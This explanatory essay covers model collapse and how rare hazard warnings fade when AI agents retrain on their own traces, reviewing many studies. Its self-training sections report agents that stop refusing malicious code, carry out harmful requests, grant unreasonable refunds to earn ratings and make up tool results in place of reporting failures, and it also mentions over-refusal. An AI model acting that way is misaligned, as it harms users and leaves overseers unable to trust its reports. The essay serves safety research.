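After six rounds with noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, and anyone who monitored only that percentage would have seen no decline. But the core had fallen to 57.4% of its reference share. In each round, the noise pushed typical bags away from the core and pushed some T-shirts across the classifier's boundary, so they counted as bags.

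The noise caused much of the loss, since the core kept 81.9% of its reference share without it. Rarity and a smaller supply of real images could also cause losses. In another set of runs without noise, bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the real images, and each pool contained 16 to 76 fresh real images. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the core ended below half its reference share. More than 20% of runs failed in 15 of the 16 settings.

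The noise experiment covers one pair of image classes at one level of rarity, with a tiny training pool of 128 images, and it does not involve text or warnings. In text, too, the size of a category and the condition of its core may move in opposite directions, and a developer can check for this.

For warnings, a core example might name the hazard, the conditions and the consequence, such as "this password also unlocks the payment system, so changing it now could stop payments". A borderline example might be "take care when changing passwords". This comparison is an inference from the image study, but there are reasons to expect generic cautions to outlive specific warnings.

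One reason is the number of copies. Suppose 30 of the 50 warning traces include some version of "check before changing a live system", and each also names its own hazard. By the same calculation as before, the chance of losing the general caution within five generations is below 0.01%, compared with 73% for each hazard. If the company counted warnings by keyword search, the total could hold steady while the successor's warnings became less and less useful.

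Rare records also die out because of how models handle missing context. Riis studied models that predict each word from the words just before it and use a shorter context when the longer one never appeared in their training data. After several generations, the long contexts that led to distinctive phrases had disappeared, so the models used shorter ones. Their text stayed fluent but became more generic. Similarly, a successor that no longer has an example of what follows "this password also unlocks" might continue with something that commonly follows "password".

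Image models can lose detail even if they learn perfectly. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise step by step. Developers stop the process slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, which leaves a little noise in every image. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that recursive training compounds the effect of this noise and suppresses fine structure more strongly than coarse structure. Language models usually write token by token and do not have this fault, so the result supports the general pattern but does not show how fast it would affect text.

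### Where models do more than copy

Real language models learn patterns that many examples share, which can make a rare warning more or less likely to survive retraining. A model that only copied frequencies would treat each of the fifty hazards separately.

A pattern shared by several warnings is more likely to survive than any single warning. In each of the fifty traces, the agent noticed that something was wrong and told someone. A successor could learn that habit from all fifty traces, and by the calculation the habit would then have almost no chance of disappearing within ten generations. The successor might then warn about a hazard that had no record in its training data, so records of that hazard could reappear after falling to zero.

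Harm comes when a pattern overrides an exception, as can happen in language. English speakers add "-ed" to a new verb if they have never heard its past tense, so regular forms don't need to be recorded individually. But nobody can work out "went" from "go", and if examples of "went" became too rare, learners would say "goed".

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, found a similar tendency in language models. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the models' own text for ten generations, with 50,000 passages per generation, restarting from the original base model each time. Rare variants disappeared before common ones, and word forms became more regular in English, German and Turkish. Chance was not the only cause, because the sampling settings (a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling at 95%) favored more likely words.

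Guo and colleagues also measured how systematically sentence structure matched meaning. The score rose to a peak of 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who tested only the first few generations might therefore see more consistent reports and conclude that retraining was doing no harm.

Generalization can also merge similar cases. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) notes that in studies where people or models learn from earlier learners' output, they can forget the differences between closely related items. Suppose one backup script deletes its source files when the disk is full, and another does so when two copies run at once. Traces about the two scripts could reinforce each other at first, since both teach that backup scripts can delete their sources. If the model later confuses the two conditions, an agent might check the disk before running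 the second script, mistaking that for the right precaution.

How the company trains the successor affects which lessons survive. Le compared restarting each generation from the original pre-trained weights with continuing from the previous generation's weights. Every training set was 30% fresh human data and 70% text from the previous model.

For research abstracts, restarting from the original weights each generation worked better than inheriting the previous generation's weights. Models that inherited their weights became worse at predicting rare words and were still deteriorating after ten generations. Inheriting worked better for 2,000 invented facts about where fictional people lived, as long as the facts did not change. In the later generations, models that inherited their weights gave the right city 65% of the time, compared with 19% for models that restarted. The original weights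 contained useful vocabulary for the abstracts but no information about the fictional people.

Warnings could divide in the same way. General knowledge, such as the danger of changing a live database without a backup, is probably already in the pre-trained weights, so restarting from them would restore it. A fact about one company's password, like a fact about a fictional person, is probably not in those weights. If its record disappears from the data, restarting erases it, while inherited weights might preserve it for a time. This is an inference from experiments with small models and simple facts, in which inherited weights also kept facts that had become false.

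Whether a surviving habit can replace a lost record depends on what the agent can see during its run. A successor that still checks database addresses could catch the wrong address again, because it appears in the command. But if a password also unlocks the payment system, the successor might not notice until it had changed the password and payments had stopped.

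## Replacing, mixing and accumulating old records

The calculation that left about 13 of the fifty hazards after five generations assumes that the company stops using its original 10,000 traces once the first successor has written new ones. Many experiments on recursive training make the same assumption, and the main objection to their forecasts is that developers can keep their old data. Shumailov and colleagues themselves blame the loss of tails on "indiscriminate use" of model-generated content. Van Duijn and colleagues call collapse the defining risk of training agents on their own output, but they say the standard remedy is simply to keep anchoring the data in real human text.

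A developer can treat old data in three ways. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data, meaning data that a model produced. Under accumulation, the developer adds each new batch to the archive and trains on all of it. Under mixing, each generation trains on synthetic data and a set share of real data. Data counts as "real" here if it came from outside the training loop, so the first 10,000 traces in the running example are real even though an agent wrote them.

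### Why keeping old data limits the average error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing old data with accumulating it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They used TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters were trained on the stories and then generated a new collection of the same size. The next model was trained from scratch, either on the new collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

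Under replacement, the error on held-out stories rose for every model size and sampling temperature that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried. By the eighth round, a 125-million-parameter model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulated collections are larger, which might have explained the difference, so they also trained models on equally large collections that were entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than under replacement, so the larger volume was not enough to prevent the decline without the original stories.

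They also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts an output from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model fits T real observations, whose outputs include random noise with variance σ². Each later batch has the same inputs, but the latest model supplies the outputs, with fresh noise added. After n models, the expected error is

replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

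The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 models, the error is 100 times that of the first model under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. Accumulation limits the error because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. If the developer instead replaces the data each round with an ever larger synthetic batch, the terms shrink as 1/i, and the error reaches about 5.2 times the first model's after 100 models and keeps growing.

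This limit applies to the average error of a model that has no rare categories to lose. In another experiment, closer to the question of warnings, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image generators on photographs of celebrities' faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories, even though the original photographs were in every training set. The researchers noticed this by looking at sample images and did not count the glasses, so it only suggests that a record can stay in the data while the model stops producing anything like it.

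Accumulation also has theoretical limits. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided each round's sample is large enough. It also constructs cases where those assumptions don't hold and accumulation fails arbitrarily quickly. These cases are artificial, but they show that accumulation isn't guaranteed to prevent collapse in every kind of model.

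### What counts as collapse

Much of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as average error on real data rising catastrophically, rising at all, or growing without limit. Four define it by the content of the output: its variety shrinks to nothing, whole groups of real data vanish or blur together, the tail of rare data disappears, or the model produces material unlike any real data. The last defines it as a change in scaling, where extra data stop improving a model at the usual rate.

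Researchers who define collapse differently can disagree about the same graph. A team led by Sina Alemohammad trained a face generator partly on its own images, and the generator's error doubled by the fifth round, then leveled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

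The definition that matters for warnings is the disappearance of the tail, which barely affects average error. If the successor's loss on warning traces starts equal to its loss on other traces and then doubles, the average loss rises by only 0.5%, because warnings make up 0.5% of the data. The bounded-error theorem could therefore hold even if a company's agent had forgotten every hazard.

Averages can also mislead by hiding what happens in a single chain of training runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a single chain, because nobody can afford to train many chains of large models and average them. In the running example, the expected number of warnings stayed at 50 while most of the hazards disappeared from the records.

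Schaeffer and colleagues also list the conditions they consider realistic for training large models on web text. Computing power, the amount of data and its quality all increase, synthetic data are added to the real data instead of replacing them, and the share of real data falls. They point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Under these conditions they expect no catastrophic rise in average error. They do expect real tail data to disappear, but say it is unclear how much will be lost and how quickly.

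Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent. Still, the forecast about tails is more credible because it concedes a point against the position paper's general argument. Schaeffer and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, no one had connected any measure other than average error to how data accumulate.

Their estimate of how long collapse takes shows why the definition of collapse matters. In the simplest model of repeated sampling, the number of rounds before every item becomes identical is proportional to the size of the data set multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For web-scale data, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But in the first round, the same process has a 37% chance of losing a hazard that appears in only one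 record.

Their conditions also describe the web, which differs from an agent's traces. Schaeffer and colleagues say that leading laboratories have already collected large stores of human text, so nobody needs to make a special effort to preserve it. But a company's traces exist only on its own systems, and one setting can delete them all.

### How much synthetic data models tolerate

Mixing looks less promising in theory. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which more data can stop improving a model even when as little as 0.1% of the data is synthetic. If this held for large language models, mixing would hardly help.

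Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested mixtures on a larger scale, training more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the text was unfiltered web pages. Another model wrote the rest by rephrasing web pages or composing textbook chapters from topics found on the web.

Models trained on large amounts of data reached the same error five to ten times faster with a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text than with web text alone. The best share of synthetic text was always below half and tended towards about 30% for rephrased pages. Models trained on textbooks alone did notably worse on many kinds of text. Rephrasings by a 70-billion-parameter model were no more useful than those by an 8-billion-parameter model, and sometimes less useful.

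These results count against the claim that any synthetic data does harm, at least over a single round of training, which is all that Kang and colleagues tested. Part of the benefit may come from cleaning up messy web pages, since the comparison text was unfiltered. They also found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than web text. Their models predicted a word badly if it was common in the tests but rare or absent in the training data, and no single source covered all such words.

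A rephrased page keeps much of the real document it starts from, whereas a generated textbook chapter starts from little more than a topic. The same difference may apply to agent traces. A company that rewrites real traces would then be more likely to preserve the hazards they record than one that asks its agent to invent practice runs, although the rewriting could drop the warnings, as compaction often does.

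In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the synthetic share more finely. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on data that was 0% to 50% synthetic, without filtering out bad examples. The table gives scores after one round for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the only size at which they ran every combination.

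| Task | No synthetic data | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 58.3 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| School mathematics | 24.1 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 68.2 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| Programming | 18.9 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 |

Scores fell by at most 1.3 points when synthetic examples replaced 20% of the real ones, and by 3 to 5 points when they replaced 30%. Larger models lost less. On mathematics at 30%, the smallest model lost 38% of its original score and the largest lost 16%. Some of the loss may come from having fewer real examples.

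Du and colleagues conclude that up to 20% is safe, and that a model's confidence becomes unreliable before its accuracy falls. They base the second conclusion on a table in which mathematics accuracy at 30% is 23.8% after the first round, then 21.3% and 18.9%. But elsewhere they give 19.3% for that same first round, which would mean that accuracy had already dropped sharply. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, developers should not rely on confidence as an early warning. The 20% threshold comes from average scores on five tests of common tasks, so a model could pass them all and still omit a rare warning, such as a note that a rollback was never tested.

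Mixing can also change a model's confidence while barely affecting its accuracy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 3,000 questions and trained it on its own answers, repeating both steps for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. After correcting for the model's initial overconfidence, they found its average confidence ended 4.9 points above its accuracy. When they replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, accuracy ended at 56.9%, but average confidence ended 19 points below accuracy.

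The test used multiple-choice questions, not decisions about when to stop. But an agent that escalates whenever its confidence falls below a threshold could escalate too rarely after the first kind of training and too often after the second. A developer who added real data to protect warnings would also need to check for over-refusal.

Sumit and colleagues traced the growing confidence to training on each answer twice and using nucleus sampling. When they made one pass over answers sampled from the full distribution, the variety of the model's output stayed flat over the rounds they measured, though they ran this version only once.

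### One data point from outside

*Lost in Retraining*, a preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), studies exponential families, a group of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. It states that the effect of outside data depends on the model and on where the data come from. King's College London's May 2026 announcement of the work, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, made a stronger claim, reporting that a single data point from the outside world prevented collapse "in all cases".

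Jangjoo and colleagues give an example with ten switches, each of which can be up or down. The model learns how often switches are up, generates new settings, and learns again from those. Without outside data, all the switches eventually settle in the same position and stay there. In a simulation, adding one outside setting to the 50 that the model generated in each round kept it from ever getting stuck. By their analysis, a single outside point has this effect even when the amount of self-generated data grows without limit. It can matter even among millions of generated points because it pushes the model in the same direction every round, while the random errors have no consistent direction.

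Avoiding permanent collapse protects rare items only weakly. Suppose the company replaces its traces each round but adds one random outside trace, and 0.5% of outside traces contain a warning. On average, a warning would arrive once every 200 rounds. Each of the fifty hazards appears in one outside trace in 10,000, so a warning about a particular hazard would arrive once every 10,000 rounds. A single new record would often disappear again within a few generations.

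Another of their examples can be used to quantify this. It concerns a count, such as the number of warnings in a trace, that follows a Poisson distribution with a true average of ϑ₀. If m outside points are added each round, the model's estimate of that average never settles, and in the long run it follows a gamma distribution with shape 2mϑ₀. With m = 1 and ϑ₀ = 0.005, the shape is 0.01, and the model's warning rate is below one hundredth of its true value about 92% of the time. With 1,000 outside traces per round, the shape would be 10, and the rate would usually stay within about a third of the true value. To keep the rate near its true value, each round needs enough outside data to include several warnings.

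The team has yet to show that the result holds for large language models. King's College London reports evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the researchers hope to test larger ones. Yasser Roudi, one of the researchers, says in Moore-Colyer's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* that engineers can already use the findings, although more work is needed.

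Two other results suggest that collapse depends on more than the amount of real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its teacher learns only from stable sources, but it collapses if its data can be traced back to a model with no stable sources. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training objective, without adding real data, so that the model ignores any token it already predicts with high confidence. This gives uncommon text more influence. According to Sumit and colleagues, the change lets a model tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before it collapses.

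### What accumulation does for the fifty warnings

Suppose the company now keeps its original traces and adds 10,000 new ones in every round. A filter with a relative retention w of 0.5 applies only to the new traces. Each successor trains on the whole archive and writes warnings at the rate they occur there. The filter then roughly halves the share of warnings in the new batch.

In the first round, about 25 new warnings join the original 50. That makes 75 warnings in 20,000 traces, or 0.375%. Over several rounds,

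share after t rounds ≈ initial share × (1 + w)/2 × (2 + w)/3 × … × (t + w)/(t + 1)

After five rounds, the archive has 60,000 traces and about 136 warnings, a share of 0.23%, compared with 0.016% under replacement.

The next table compares this policy with two others. In one, the company trains only on the three most recent batches. In the other, a tenth of every training set consists of fresh outside traces, 0.5% of which contain warnings, and the rest is the latest filtered batch.

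| Rounds | Replacement | Last three batches | One tenth fresh traces | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 0.016% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.17% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.09% | 0.06% |

Accumulation keeps the highest share of warnings for the first few dozen rounds, but that share never stops falling, because each new batch has a smaller proportion of warnings than the archive it joins. With fresh traces, the share settles at about 0.09%. Fresh traces record current hazards, so they can hold the share of warnings steady even while all of the original fifty disappear. Accumulation keeps the original fifty, but warnings make up less and less of the data.

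Replacement and accumulation differ most clearly in how they affect escalations. Suppose again that 20 of the 50 warnings are escalations and that the filter rejects every new one. Under replacement, none would remain after the first round. Under accumulation, all 20 would still be in the archive after five rounds, but their share would have fallen from 0.2% to 0.033%.

It isn't clear what a model learns from a record that is one in 60,000. If the company trains on the whole archive, the model is still trained on each original warning as many times as before, but among six times as many traces, most of which show an agent carrying on with its work. The missing glasses in the face experiment suggest that a model doesn't always learn something just because it is in the data. The calculation covers only the share of warnings in the training data, and no published experiment appears to have measured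 how successor models respond to warnings diluted in this way.

### How old records drop out anyway

Accumulating old records helps only if training reuses them, and several common practices prevent that. Reinforcement learning on current runs doesn't use the archive, and fine-tuning on an archive that grows every round takes more compute each time.

A company with a fixed budget might train on a random 10,000 traces each time. Schaeffer and colleagues describe experiments like this, in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each model sees only a sample. The error appeared to stabilize, although no theory explained this at the time. In the running example, the sample in the fifth round would include about eight of the original fifty warnings, and after 100 rounds only about every second sample would include one. A record missed in one round stays in the archive, so the next sample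 may include it. But its inclusion would depend on chance unless the company reserved a quota for the originals.

A recency filter does more damage. If the company trains on only the last three batches, no original trace remains by the third round, and from then on the share of warnings falls by about 28% per round. Developers have a sensible reason to prefer new traces, since old ones may describe software that no longer exists, but the filter discards old warnings about faults that appear every few years along with those about retired scripts.

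Deletion schedules permanently remove original records, and how much this matters depends on how often the company retrains. A five-year limit, like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms, would keep the originals through thousands of training cycles at Cursor's pace of one every five hours, but through about five at a company that retrains once a year.

A useful warning often has to name the customer, account or password it concerns, so privacy rules could affect warnings more than other records. If the company deletes every trace with such details, it may lose a larger share of its warnings than of its routine work. If it blanks out the details instead, the remaining text may urge caution without identifying the hazard.

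The calculation also assumes that the company never applies the filter to the archive. Running the same filter over old traces a second time would change little, but developers improve their filters, and Schaeffer and colleagues list rising data quality as one of the realistic conditions of training. If the company applied a new filter to the whole archive in each round, and each filter removed half of the remaining warnings but no routine traces, only one or two of the original fifty warnings would be left after five rounds.

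## Whether warnings disappear before other rare content

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance on rare entities and unusual cases deteriorates early in recursive training, but this finding does not distinguish warnings from other rare records. Testing whether warnings disappear first would require comparing them with equally rare neutral content.

Suppose one trace contains the remark "this password also unlocks the payment system" and another contains "this password dates from the 2019 office move". Each appears once in 10,000 traces, so by chance alone both are equally likely to disappear.

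### Why warnings might go first

The most obvious reason is a filter that discards runs in which the agent didn't finish the job. It keeps a run in which the agent mentions the office move and carries on, but discards one in which the agent stops to ask about the payment system.

An agent also needs a reason to give a warning. It could mention the office move in any run that involves the password, but it has little reason to mention the payment system unless someone wants the password changed. If none of the successor's 10,000 tasks calls for that, no new trace will contain the warning, even if the successor would have given it when asked. The next model, trained only on those traces, has nothing to learn it from. Some neutral facts also come up only in certain situations, but an agent has very few chances to write about a hazard that arises once a year.

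Varied wording can also put warnings at a disadvantage. An agent might report a routine fact in a stock phrase but open a warning with "careful", "wait", "before", "note" or "however". Suppose the routine remark and the warning each have a 10% chance of appearing at a given point in a run, and in each case the other 90% goes to a single alternative. The remark always opens with the same word, while the warning has five possible opening words, each with a 2% chance. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 reduces the remark to 6.0% and the warning to 4.1%. If each successor learns the new odds exactly, five rounds reduce the remark to 0.12% and the warning to about 0.005%. The warning loses more because this temperature acts on each word separately and reduces unlikely words most. Sampling from the learned probabilities would remove this disadvantage.

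One experiment compares different kinds of content that appear about equally often, although it involves no retraining. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article along chains of 100 model calls. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts. The article, which gives most of its details only once, reports a city council's 6–3 vote to renovate three libraries. It includes a dissenting record, the objection of a councilman who voted against the plan. He calls the timeline unrealistic, predicts cost overruns and cites a parks project that went 40% over budget.

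On average, about a third of the 26 details the researchers tracked remained at the end of the chain, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain and the vote count in 30% of them. Claims and hedges had a half-life of one step, and percentages and quotations lasted only slightly longer. Almost everything the councilman said falls into those categories, so someone who read the last message might learn that three members voted no, but not why.

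The experiment shows that claims, doubts and supporting evidence, which make up most of a warning, can be lost much more easily than names and places. It does not show that models drop objections faster than endorsements, because these categories also include the library director's praise for the project. The test used one article and one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and covered only how the model condenses text, not the effects of training on the result.

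Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging in confidence from very tentative to absolutely certain. Over 100 steps, the versions converged on a moderate level of confidence. If warnings behave the same way, a tentative one would sound firmer after several summaries and an urgent one less urgent, which could make them harder to tell apart.

### Why warnings might last longer

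Text that surprises a model can change its weights more than routine text does. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to nonsense, that each contained one of twelve keywords. They mixed a single text into a model's ordinary training and measured how much more likely the text's keyword became in other contexts. In one text, people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model wrote that polluted water could be vermilion.

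Sun and colleagues found that training a model on a text affected its other answers more when the model had initially assigned the text's keyword a lower probability. The effect was clear when that probability was below about one in 1,000, and slight above that. The pattern appeared in three families of models, and after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training batches apart. It was much weaker when they put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

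The warning "This password also unlocks the payment system" could have a similar effect, since little in a model's earlier training would lead it to expect the word "payment" there. But the experiment presented its examples far more often. With eight examples in a batch, one presentation every 20 batches is one example in 160, whereas each warning in the running example is one trace in 10,000. The side effects could also do harm, because a successor might start to connect other passwords with the payment system and stop work unnecessarily.

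Models can also remember text they have seen only a few times. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) describes models that learned a set of sentences and then trained on new ones. Their recall of natural sentences declined gradually but was still above chance after 100,000 further updates, while their recall of random word sequences fell to chance after about ten updates. A warning in plain English might therefore last a long time in weights that one generation inherits from another.

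Recognition (telling a studied sentence from a new one) generally held up better than recall. Recall matters more for recursive training, because a model that recognizes a warning but never writes it doesn't add that warning to its successor's training data.

General caution is better protected than a specific warning because developers can restore it by restarting from pre-trained weights or renew it with safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tried safety training on a model that had trained on coding problems it generated itself. The model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%. Training on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety raised it to 62.75%, recovering most of the loss. But a general safety data set would not contain the fact about the company's password.

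If a company filters nothing and samples from the learned probabilities, surprise might even help the warning outlast the remark about the office move. But if a success filter discards the trace, the model never trains on the warning, so surprise has no effect. The argument that warnings disappear first is therefore much stronger for escalations that leave a task unfinished than for near-miss reports in successful runs.

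### What self-training does to cautious behaviour

Several teams have measured whether agents become less cautious as they learn from their own work. Shao and colleagues introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads an agent to behave in unintended or harmful ways. They studied changes to weights and memory separately.

To study changes in weights, they tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which one model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. A program checks the answers, and the method uses no outside data. The table shows how often the models responded safely to 400 harmful requests and how often the two coding models refused to write malicious software.

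| Starting model | Safe responses, before | After | Malicious code refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 59.5% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% | 57.0% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% | 63.5% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 5.0% |

The researchers repeated the training for 200 steps, testing the model every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. The coding problems were harmless. To look for the cause, the team collected the correct solutions from the self-training process and fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter coding model on those alone. The model's rate of safe responses fell to 52.25%, lower than the 63.5% after reinforcement learning. Developers fine-tune agents on successful runs in a similar way. The result suggests that training on successes can reduce caution even if none of the data is unsafe.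 Shao and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it covers only one model.

They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. After this training, it completed something unsafe in 55.3% of 140 risky situations, up from 39.5%. Before training, the agent refused a request to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, and it avoided clicking on phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the request and no longer avoided the websites.

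Part of the increase may come from greater skill. SEAgent's success on ordinary tasks in five programs rose by 18 to 28 points, and an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones. But skill does not explain why it stopped refusing, and a separate measure of the agent's unsafe intent also worsened in most categories.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found larger losses in three small models that started with strong safety training. They tested each model on 520 harmful requests before and after 500 steps of self-training. With one of the two training methods, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for the Qwen model, from 98.7% to 75.4% for the Gemma model and from 96.2% to 72.1% for the Llama model. Most of the decline came within the first 200 steps.

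Liu and colleagues then identified less than 2% of the model's internal features as strongly affecting whether it refused. Penalizing changes to those features during training kept the refusal rate above 95%, with about the same gains in ability. Rewarding safe answers instead preserved only part of the caution and slowed the gains. The penalty can also make a model refuse harmless requests, but it is uncertain how often. The paper reports over-refusal below 18% at a penalty strength of 0.8, but elsewhere gives the strength as 0.1.

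This method can protect a habit without an archive of examples. But the researchers found the features using prompts that asked for harmful things, so protecting those features might not preserve the habit of reporting a wrong database address, and would not preserve a fact about one password.

### What changes in memory alone can do

An agent can also become less cautious while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, a coding system unrelated to SEAgent. SE-Agent used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B to work on 50 software problems for three rounds, and wrote notes on strategies from its experience. The team then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% without the notes and 54.4% with them. When told to treat the notes only as references, it refused 66.9%.

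The notes also made the prompt longer and came with advice to learn from earlier successes, so this test cannot show whether their content caused the drop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a control for length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents first built a memory from harmless tasks, on simulated websites or in a simulated household, and then faced harmful tasks. The share of harmful tasks that succeeded rose in all seven models and on all three benchmarks.

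For the control, the researchers tested five of the models with the remembered experience removed and the standing instructions lengthened by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that succeeded.

| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
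| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the experience caused most of the increase. Retrieving more entries from memory made the agents less safe, although every entry was harmless. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and found that, in most of them, the remembered steps had encouraged the agent to carry out the task. The memory described how to proceed but contained almost nothing about when to stop. Adding refusals to the memory limited the harm but also impaired harmless work.

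Some unsafe responses occurred because the memory helped the agent format its output correctly, not because the agent became less cautious. In the household tests, these made up 18% to 39% of the changed cases, depending on the model. Without the memory, the agent had failed at the harmful task because of formatting errors.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent remembered its past ratings. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its rate of unsafe decisions had jumped because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. One record among 10,000 training traces would be unlikely to affect a model's weights as much. A single warning in an agent's notes might be as influential as that refund record if the harness retrieves it at the right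 moment.

### Why refusals are only a proxy for warnings

An agent could refuse every harmful request and still fail to report a near miss, because the two tasks require different abilities. A request for malicious code is itself dangerous, and developers train models specifically to refuse such requests. In a near miss, the request is usually legitimate, so the agent has to notice a problem in its surroundings, such as a wrong database address, and then decide to write it down.

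The decline may also have a cause other than the loss of tails. *Context Collapse* distinguishes model collapse from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had learned. Shao and colleagues describe SEAgent's loss of risk awareness as catastrophic forgetting. Such forgetting can happen in one round of training, even on plentiful, varied data. In the memory experiments, the model itself lost nothing, and deleting the notes would restore its earlier behaviour.

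These studies indicate that agents that learn from their own successful work can quickly become less cautious, perhaps well before any rare record has disappeared. None of the studies tested whether the same agents had also forgotten other rare content, such as an obscure file format, so it is unknown whether they lose caution faster.

One smaller experiment comes closer to testing warnings, because it measures whether an agent reports a problem that nobody asked it about. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool and made sure the tool did not work. An honest agent would report the failure, which is a simple form of escalation. With a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, Qwen3-Coder-480B made up a result in 73.3% of the tasks, compared with 63.3% without the memory. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 60% to 70%. Each increase is only three tasks, so the experiment needs repeating.

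### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have planted warnings and neutral facts at equal frequency and followed both through several generations of models, although most of the methods needed already exist. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes code models from four families that trained on their own output for five rounds, using different review rules to select which programs to keep. Every model ended below its starting score on two coding benchmarks, and no rule was best throughout. A test of warnings could use the same loop and track the planted warnings and neutral facts as well as the scores.

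It could work as follows:

1. Write pairs of records, each with a warning and a neutral fact about the same object, such as the password that unlocks the payment system and the password that dates from the office move. Match them for length, position and how surprising the model finds them, since Sun and colleagues found that surprise predicts a text's influence.
2. Place half of the warnings and half of the neutral facts in runs that finish the task, and the rest in runs that stop early. Otherwise, a filter that removes unfinished runs could make it look as if models forget warnings more easily.
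3. Train two lines of successors from the same starting model. In one line, each generation learns from a random sample of its predecessor's traces. In the other, it learns from an equally large sample of successful traces.
4. Give every generation the same mix of tasks, including situations in which each planted record would be relevant. The hazards should be impossible to discover from the task itself, so that an agent can warn about them only if it has learned of them.

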